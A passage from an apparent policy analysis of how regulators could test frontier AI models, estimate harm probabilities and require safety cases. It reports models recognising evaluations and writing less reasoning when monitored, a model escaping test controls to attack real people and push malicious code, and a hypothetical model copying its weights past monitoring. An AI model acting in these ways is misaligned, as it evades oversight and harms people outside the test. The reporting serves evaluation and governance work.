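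The evaluators then need a baseline. If the model works alone, they can compare it with a human expert or other models. The best American models reached step 28.5 of the network attack on average, and the two most reliable completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts. If the worry is that a model helps people do harm, the evaluators compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. The difference is called uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

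The choice of baseline can determine a test's result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer of the Beam model compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3 on planning a biological attack. The Beam group scored much lower, although the trial was too small for statistical significance. That comparison helps show whether releasing Beam makes the world more dangerous than it already is. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release can look harmless while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act points toward a stricter baseline, because it excludes only information that people could get from a source other than an AI model.

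Finally, before seeing any results, the regulator sets a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which stricter safeguards are required. Kimi K3 would cross a threshold of "completes the network attack at least once in ten attempts" but fall well short of "completes it half the time." Both sound reasonable, and after the test each side would prefer the one that suited it. Companies do change their own thresholds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes, but a regulator would want to hear them before the next model is tested against the new threshold.

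*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out such criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and applies them to a model tested before its release. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited people with a little scientific training and split them into three groups. One group planned an attack using only public tools, one planned with the model from the start, and one planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's in several of the four fields, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A legal threshold of "expert-level instructions" would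 therefore have been met in more fields than a threshold of "material uplift."

The study's threshold for harm is also higher than the federal bill's. Its scenarios all involved at least 100 casualties, while the FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a plan to seriously injure 60 people would concern the regulator but fall outside the test.

### Two trials of help with biology

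*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work on harmless tasks that require the skills used in producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

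Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

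The trial was too weak to prove that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anybody in either group completed the series. If AI had doubled the odds of completing it, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The outcome also depended on which models people used. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which makes the success rate among them 41%. Bad advice from the models therefore seems to explain much of the failure.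 The 2026 models they examined no longer make several of those mistakes. A regulator that applied the 2025 result to a 2026 model would be relying on errors that developers have since fixed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study done entirely on computers, had very different results. It gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI had also attempted four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

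Both studies used much the same generation of models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is probably right, so a test's result depends heavily on the task chosen. A regulator would have found a large uplift if it had tested those models on digital tasks, but little or none if it had tested them in a laboratory. A laboratory trial is closer to how the harm would occur, but it takes months, by which time the developer may have released a better model.

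### What a clean record proves

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model's safeguards fail, runs n trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If it is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

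After 300 trials with no failures, the regulator can say only that the failure rate is probably under 1%. It would need about 300,000 such trials to say that the rate is probably under 1 in 100,000. A single failure raises the upper bound to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so after one failure in 300 trials the regulator can say only that the rate is probably under 1.6%.

The rule also applies to abilities. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 browser flaws, while the best models averaged 20. Even with no successes on 41 flaws, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, which might be enough for an attacker who can run the model on hundreds of flaws.

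Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people try and how much harm each failure does, which the next section covers. For rare, severe failures, the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical. If each trial were a network attack that used its full 100 million tokens, 300,000 trials would take 30 trillion tokens, about as much text as developers use to train a large model.

Independent trials are also hard to get. Rewording one dangerous request 300 times is closer to running one trial than 300, because whatever makes the model refuse one version will probably make it refuse the others. Attackers keep trying requests until they find one that works, then reuse it and share it, so a safeguard that fails on 1 random request in 10,000 may fail every time for someone who has found the right wording.

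The calculation's most important assumption is that test conditions match real use. The regulator can use 300 trials to predict the results of similar trials. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing, 300,000 trials would give a very precise estimate of its behavior in tests but might provide no information about its behavior elsewhere.

### Models that recognize tests

That assumption is now in serious doubt. On December 2, 2026, the UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one test, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI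 found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from real jobs. Considering that something might be a test is different from concluding that it is one, and the model might raise the same suspicion just as often in real jobs. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better. A regulator would need to know how often the suspicion arises in ordinary use, and what the model does differently when it does.

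A model that suspects a test might behave well for the evaluators, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. It might also treat real people as part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated reconstruction of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real. Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether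 the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

The most natural remedy is to make tests so realistic that the model can't tell it is being tested, but realism can be dangerous. UK AISI had allowed internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, and Mythos 5 used that access to reach real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It was ready to resume most of its testing by October. These changes were sensible, but they also make the tests a little less realistic, because an attacker's computer has no such controls.

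Evaluators can also review how models behaved when no one was testing their conduct. After the escapes described earlier, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own testing and training, for signs of unauthorized internet access. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four.

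In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no chance to break into anything, so four incidents in 481 million is a misleadingly low failure rate. All four came from tests by one outside partner, whose setup had mistakenly connected the model to the internet. The relevant rate is the number of break-ins divided by the number of real opportunities, but those opportunities are far fewer than the records and harder to count. Records of customers' use would be even closer to what a regulator wants to know, but they exist only after release. They can reveal a pattern of small failures in time to fix it, but they are little help with a failure that kills many people the first time it happens.

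The third remedy is to look inside the model. Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity to detect whether it is treating a situation as a test, even if it doesn't write that down. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, this awareness appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. A better experiment would suppress the internal signal, run the test again and compare the results. The comparison could still mislead, because suppressing one signal may disturb others. An outside evaluator would also need deep access to the model to try it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects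 the problem to grow because more capable models should be better at concealing that they have noticed a test.

### Whether the tests can carry legal weight

These tests are uncertain enough to question whether a law should depend on them. In June 2026, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework that would require government evaluations before release. Khan (2026) argues that the proposal's most important requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist." She says that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed tests, and that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

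Khan's main worry is that Congress can override state laws in a day, while the evaluation methods will take years to develop, so there could be a long period with neither working state rules nor a working federal test. She is also concerned that OpenAI's proposal would have the government's center develop its methods together with the companies it measures, because whoever defines the measurement largely decides what counts as dangerous.

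Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, starts from the same fact but draws a different conclusion. A day later, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she wrote that "the tests don't exist yet" and gave this as the reason to license private verifiers instead of simply funding the government's center to run the tests. The best independent work comes from a few small organizations that depend on whatever access developers grant them. Licensing, she argues, would turn that work into an industry and draw money and talent into the science of testing. She would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models because she considers catastrophic risks too serious to leave to voluntary schemes. Hadfield has a stake in the answer because she helped develop the IVO model she recommends. But she had a good example of what happens without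 agreed tests. The government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous, and there was no neutral way to settle the dispute.

A mandate would certainly create a market for tests, but the tests might not be good, because a developer choosing between two verifiers has a reason to prefer the easier test. A mandate can also leave basic terms undefined, as Khan shows with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. But waiting has drawbacks too. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute wants to develop best practice with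 companies first, which could later inform formal standards, and is not asking for new legal requirements.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law sets different rules for different tests. Cyber tests have clear tasks and results that other evaluators can repeat, so a threshold for them could become legally binding fairly soon. For loss of control, the law could require developers to run the best available tests and hand over the full results, without yet setting a pass mark.

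The law could also impose stricter duties as soon as a model's result is above the threshold, without treating a result below it as enough to release the developer from supervision. A model that takes over a simulated network without cheating has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation, but one that fails may have lacked time, tools or a reason to try.

This rule would produce some false alarms, as developers would object. For example, the computer-based biology study could have led to stricter duties for the models of mid-2025, even though they barely helped novices in the laboratory. Later models no longer make some of the mistakes that held those novices back, however, so that alarm may have been early rather than false.

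## Estimating the probability and size of harm

A model that can take over a simulated network might cause enormous damage or almost none, depending on how many criminals get access to it, how often they succeed against real companies and how much each success costs the victims. Risk, in the technical sense, combines the probability of harm with its severity. A 1% annual chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% annual chance of 100 deaths both come to 10 expected deaths a year (the average over many years), although many people would fear the first more.

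### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. "Completes the network attack once in ten attempts" is a capability threshold, because it describes only what the model can do. If the developer limits access to a few vetted customers, the model's capability stays the same but the risk falls.

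Older industries have had risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. Their thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

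The July FRONTIER Act blurs the distinction between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. It would require a large developer to identify its "risk thresholds," but the developer would use them to assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk." A company could probably comply by listing capability thresholds, without stating a probability.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk estimates and capability tests. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would exceed that limit. After that, it would rely mainly on capability tests, because their results are much more reliable than risk estimates. Identifying those capabilities requires a risk model, which is a description of how a capability leads to harm, with a probability for each stage.

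### How nuclear regulators estimate risk

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the hazards that could start an accident, such as a fire, a burst pipe or a power cut. For each hazard they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They estimate the probability of each branch from equipment records, tests and expert judgment. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for the paths that end in disaster.

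Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Its emergency generators fail to start 1 time in 100, and in 1 of every 10 such failures, the battery-powered cooling runs out before the power returns. The probability of a meltdown by this path is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00005 a year, which is once in 20,000 years.

The regulator compares the total with a stated goal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark that large core meltdowns should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The plant in the example meets this benchmark if this is the only path to a meltdown. With two more paths of the same probability, the total would be about once in 6,700 years, and the plant would miss the benchmark. An assessment that leaves out a hazard therefore makes the plant look safer than it is.

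Multiplying failure probabilities can also mislead when one event disables several systems. In 2011, a tsunami flooded both the backup generators and the batteries at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. An engineer who treated those failures as unrelated would have calculated far too low a probability of losing both.

### The same calculation for an AI model

The method carries over to the misuse of AI. Suppose that capable groups make ten attempts a year at some kind of attack, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. A new AI model raises the chance of success to 0.3%, which gives 0.03 attacks a year. The developer's safeguards remove 80% of the increase, leaving 0.014. If each successful attack kills 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 10 a year without the model to 14 with it. The model's contribution is:

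10 attempts × 0.002 increase in success × 0.2 getting past safeguards × 1,000 deaths = 4 deaths a year

In practice, nobody would know these inputs so exactly. Changing any one of the number of attempts, the increase in success or the deaths per attack by a factor of ten moves the estimate to 0.4 or 40 added deaths a year. The share getting past safeguards could fall tenfold, to 2%, but can rise only fivefold, to 100%. The model adds 0.0004 deaths a year, or one every 2,500 years, if all four inputs are at their most favorable, and 20,000 a year if all four are at their worst.

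That range overstates the regulator's uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the safeguards figure is right, and each of the other three inputs has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of its central value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they combine to a factor of 10^√3, or about 54. The 90% range for the model's contribution is then about 0.07 to 215 deaths a year.

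The average over all those possibilities is about 75 deaths a year, because a few terrible cases outweigh many mild ones. A regulator who multiplied the central values would get 4 deaths a year. Reporting only the central estimate can therefore understate the expected harm many times over, even if every central value is reasonable.

### Estimates for cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the probability and size of harm from AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The paper models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack.

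One estimate of the damage from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies starts with a world in which criminals barely use AI. It assumes 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, or roughly $102 million a year in total. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack, such as a 65% chance of spreading from the first computer to others. As a partial check, the researchers scaled their figures up to the whole ransomware business. This implied about $600 million a year in ransom payments, fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

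The next step was to estimate how AI changes each factor. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine agreed. Each expert had to judge, for example, how many more attacks criminals would attempt if they had an AI model that could solve a certain test problem. One risk model could require 50 such estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons.

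Because this took so much work, the human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were higher, in some cases by more than ten times. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also studies language models as a substitute for expert panels. Simulated experts are cheaper, but a regulator that switched to them from human experts could make the same AI model look much safer.

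Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out improved defenses, which would lower the risk, and account for extreme losses only indirectly, which could make their risk estimates too low.

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a limit for cyber risk, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. The researchers considered a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That implies a public release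 would add around $67 billion a year. The researchers assumed many of the inputs themselves and call the percentages illustrative.

Their $1 billion figure is an annual total, while the FRONTIER Act's applies to a single incident. Many small thefts can have the same expected annual cost as a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion attack on the power grid, but only the grid attack appears to be a catastrophic risk under the bill. A regulator applying the bill would therefore need to know the probability of very large incidents, which total expected losses do not show.

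*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to that because it asked about single attacks. Its pilot survey asked experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools. This assumption roughly tripled their median probability that a worm, a self-spreading program, would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026.

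### Estimates for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical limit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) had already given numerical estimates, though with very wide ranges. The report, published by the research organization GovAI, considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It estimates how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would want to try, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

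Righetti put the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI. Suppose a trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesize an influenza virus, and that AI could also help them plan an attack. With no new safeguards, the estimate rises to about 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows about elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, largely because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

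Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median probability with AI was 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths was 8,000 a year. The agreement with Righetti's estimates is encouraging, but reading the report may have influenced theirs.

A larger survey had similar results. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts and forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 46 experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If AI enabled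 half of non-experts to make influenza, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most of the participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the estimate should then have risen toward 1.5%. A panel surveyed later in 2025 still had a median of 0.3%. That panel included different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that experts' answers to "what if" questions may not predict what experts will believe when the event happens.

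The later panel also made forecasts that researchers could check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. Technical knowledge alone is therefore a weak qualification for a panel, although one trial is not enough to establish who forecasts best.

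The panel's estimates of the probability of an outbreak varied even more. A quarter of the respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. After the respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2%.

The wording of a survey also affects its estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about harm involving more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, they gave at least a 10% chance of such harm within five years. By comparison, a 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic is about 1.5% over five years. These estimates cover different events, so they do not contradict each other, but a regulator who wanted to appear strict or lenient could easily find a survey to cite.

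### The FRONTIER Act's test

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, IVOs judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The text does not set a maximum probability or a dollar value for a life, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Benefits matter because a model that helped researchers cure a common cancer might save far more people than it endangered, and a rule that ignored those people could lead to more deaths. But benefits are hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators derived an acceptable ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation's revenues and safety record. Revenue is a poor guide to the value of AI, since a scientific discovery may help millions of people who never pay the developer. The same hacking skills that help attackers can also help defenders find and fix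 flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, says that companies must weigh those benefits to defenders as well.

The bill may also count benefits more generously than risks. It excludes the risk from information that people could get elsewhere without AI, but has no similar exclusion for benefits. Suppose a new model would provide $10 billion of value a year to its customers, who could get $9.5 billion of that from an existing model. Releasing the new model adds only $500 million a year, yet a developer could argue that its "anticipated benefits" are the full $10 billion.

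Adding up benefits and risks also hides how they are distributed. The developer and its customers receive much of the benefit, while an epidemic could kill people in countries where nobody uses the model. Nuclear regulators separately assess the risk to people who live near a plant. The US goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the accidental-death risk of people living within about a mile, even if it supplies cheap electricity to a distant city. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent protection for people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

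The most serious problem is that a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $105 billion at the US government figure he uses of $8.75 million per life. A model with $150 billion in annual benefits would therefore pass. If the developer could halve the risk with a $10 million filter, the test would not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Yet the filter would save 6,000 lives a year on average. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the filter, because it would compare the cost of each extra precaution with the harm that precaution prevents.

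At the other extreme, the test could forbid everything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity can seem infinite, so no benefit could outweigh it. The outcome would then depend on whether the IVO counted extinction as infinitely bad.

### Absolute limits and "as low as reasonably practicable"

An absolute limit avoids the problem of large benefits because it prohibits risks above a certain level, whatever the activity is worth. British safety regulation combines such limits with a requirement that companies make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Nuclear regulation has an upper and a lower limit. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, risks below the lower limit need little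 further work, and ALARP applies to risks between the two.

In the worked example, the AI model adds 0.004 attacks a year, each killing 1,000 people. If the limit were 0.001 attacks a year, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards until they removed 95% of the increase instead of 80%. If the limit were 0.01, the model would pass, but ALARP would still apply. Improving the safeguards from 80% to 90% would save an expected 2 lives a year, worth $17.5 million at the figure above. If the regulator took "grossly" to mean five times as much, the developer would have to make the improvement unless it cost more than about $88 million a year, regardless of the model's profits.

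Choosing the limit is hard, and the limits used in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, British regulators consider a probability above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss limit is 1 in a billion. The risk from the AI model in the example would be 40 times even the British limit. A developer could fairly reply that its product should be allowed a higher limit than a tunnel because it serves people worldwide. But if the limit covers the whole AI industry, each developer is allowed only a share of it.

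Critics say that ALARP is vague and can stifle innovation. It also only partly avoids the problem of infinite severity, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* presents it as a way around that problem. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, no precaution is too expensive. But the regulator can still ask which precautions are available and whether a competent developer would use them, and those questions are easier to answer than how bad extinction would be.

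Some campaigners want to go further and ban certain outcomes or abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these "red lines" to arms control and humanitarian law. An advantage of banning a specific ability is that evaluators can test for it, whereas a limit on the probability of harm requires a risk estimate first.

A limit combined with ALARP would be better than the FRONTIER Act's test, because it would require cheap precautions and prevent a model's profits from justifying unlimited risk. Congress could still let benefits count below the limit, for instance when a safeguard would block valuable medical research. But somebody would have to choose the numerical limit. Although engineers can estimate a risk, they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that choosing a limit requires public deliberation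 and that no major jurisdiction has chosen one for high-risk AI.

### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

One objection is that AI has no accident record. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail because thousands have been running for decades. For catastrophic AI risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment. Waiting for data would not help much. If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without a catastrophe would barely help us distinguish between the two. The separate steps of a risk model are easier to test, as the laboratory trial showed, and near misses can provide information about other steps.

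Unlike equipment, attackers also make decisions, so if AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people may attempt them. In the worked example, tripling the chance of success gave 0.03 attacks a year before safeguards. If the number of attempts also tripled, the result would be 0.09. Attackers may also switch to methods the safeguards don't cover, while defenders improve their systems. Righetti acknowledges that motivation and the chance of success are probably linked but leaves a formal model of the link to later work. Until researchers build one, estimates for deliberate attacks deserve less trust than estimates for equipment failures.

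Loss of control is even harder to estimate, because nobody has a reliable list of the ways it could happen. In the online discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, Jakub Krys, who worked on the SaferAI models, agreed that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case, but was less sure about cyber risk. A critic in the same discussion argued that two cybersecurity benchmarks reveal little about a new model's effects, and that it would be better to show experts everything known about the model and ask them directly. The SaferAI team conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its work. Asking experts directly would use more information, but it would make the reasons for a disagreement harder to find.

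A precise figure such as "four expected deaths a year" can also sound like a measurement, even when the true figure could easily be 50 times higher. The obvious remedy is to publish the range and the inputs along with the result. But avoiding numbers can hide disagreement, as Murray and colleagues argue, because two experts may both call a risk "significant" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. If they write down numbers for each step, they can see where they disagree.

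The best reply to these objections is that a decision to allow a model already implies an estimate of its harm. Koessler and colleagues note that companies necessarily accept some level of risk when they release a model. Suppose a regulator weighs benefits against risks and allows a model worth $10 billion a year. If it values a life at $8.75 million, it is in effect judging that the model will cause fewer than about 1,140 expected deaths a year. A regulator that doesn't write the number down still makes that judgment, but no one else can check it.

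This reply shows that regulators should make estimates, but the estimates are still not accurate enough to decide a case by themselves. An official pass mark would also give developers a reason to produce low numbers, and the uncertainty is wide enough that they could do so without obviously lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps of the risk model to different assessors, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. The regulator could also make its own estimates and have the assessors predict the results of upcoming trials. A badly wrong prediction would show the regulator which input to correct and whose forecasts to trust less.

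## Safety cases and the sorting of projects into risk tiers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator can require the developer to write one and then look for mistakes in it. The developer makes the argument because it alone has most of the evidence needed to estimate a model's risk. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and other industries have since adopted it, including aviation, healthcare and high-rise building. A good safety case is expensive to write and review, so the regulator also has to decide which projects need one.

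### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model to write code on the company's network. The developer's safety case starts with a claim, for instance that the model will not copy its own weights to an outside computer. The argument breaks this into smaller claims that are easier to check. One might be that all outgoing traffic passes through a single gateway, and another that the monitoring there would catch a transfer as large as the weights. The evidence might include network records and 500 staged attempts to move the weights out, all of which the monitoring caught. The assumptions are what the developer takes for granted, for example that the staged attempts resemble what the model would try.

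A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Somebody might find a second route out of the network, which would make one of the smaller claims false. Or the people who staged the 500 attempts might also have built the monitoring and known what it looked for, which would make the evidence real but weak. An honest safety case lists the defeaters its writers know about, including the ones they can't answer.

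*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that the claim in a safety case must be about the outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process and could be true of a dangerous model. The developer must also specify the conditions under which the argument holds. For example, a safety case that covers only the company's own engineers using the model to write code gives the regulator no reason to let the company sell it to the public.

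How much confidence a safety case justifies depends partly on how its claims fit together. If an argument needs four smaller claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 81% sure of the whole (0.95^4, if the claims are independent). Developers can raise confidence by offering two arguments that would each be enough alone. If each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both also rely on the model behaving the same way in use as in tests, and there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, the chance that both fail rises to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the assumptions that several arguments share.

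### Who has to prove what

A safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer, which matters most when there is little evidence. For example, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably under 1%. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, it has no grounds to act after those trials, and the developer can go ahead. Under a safety case, a developer that must prove the failure rate is under 1 in 10,000 has to wait until it has run about 30,000 trials without a failure.

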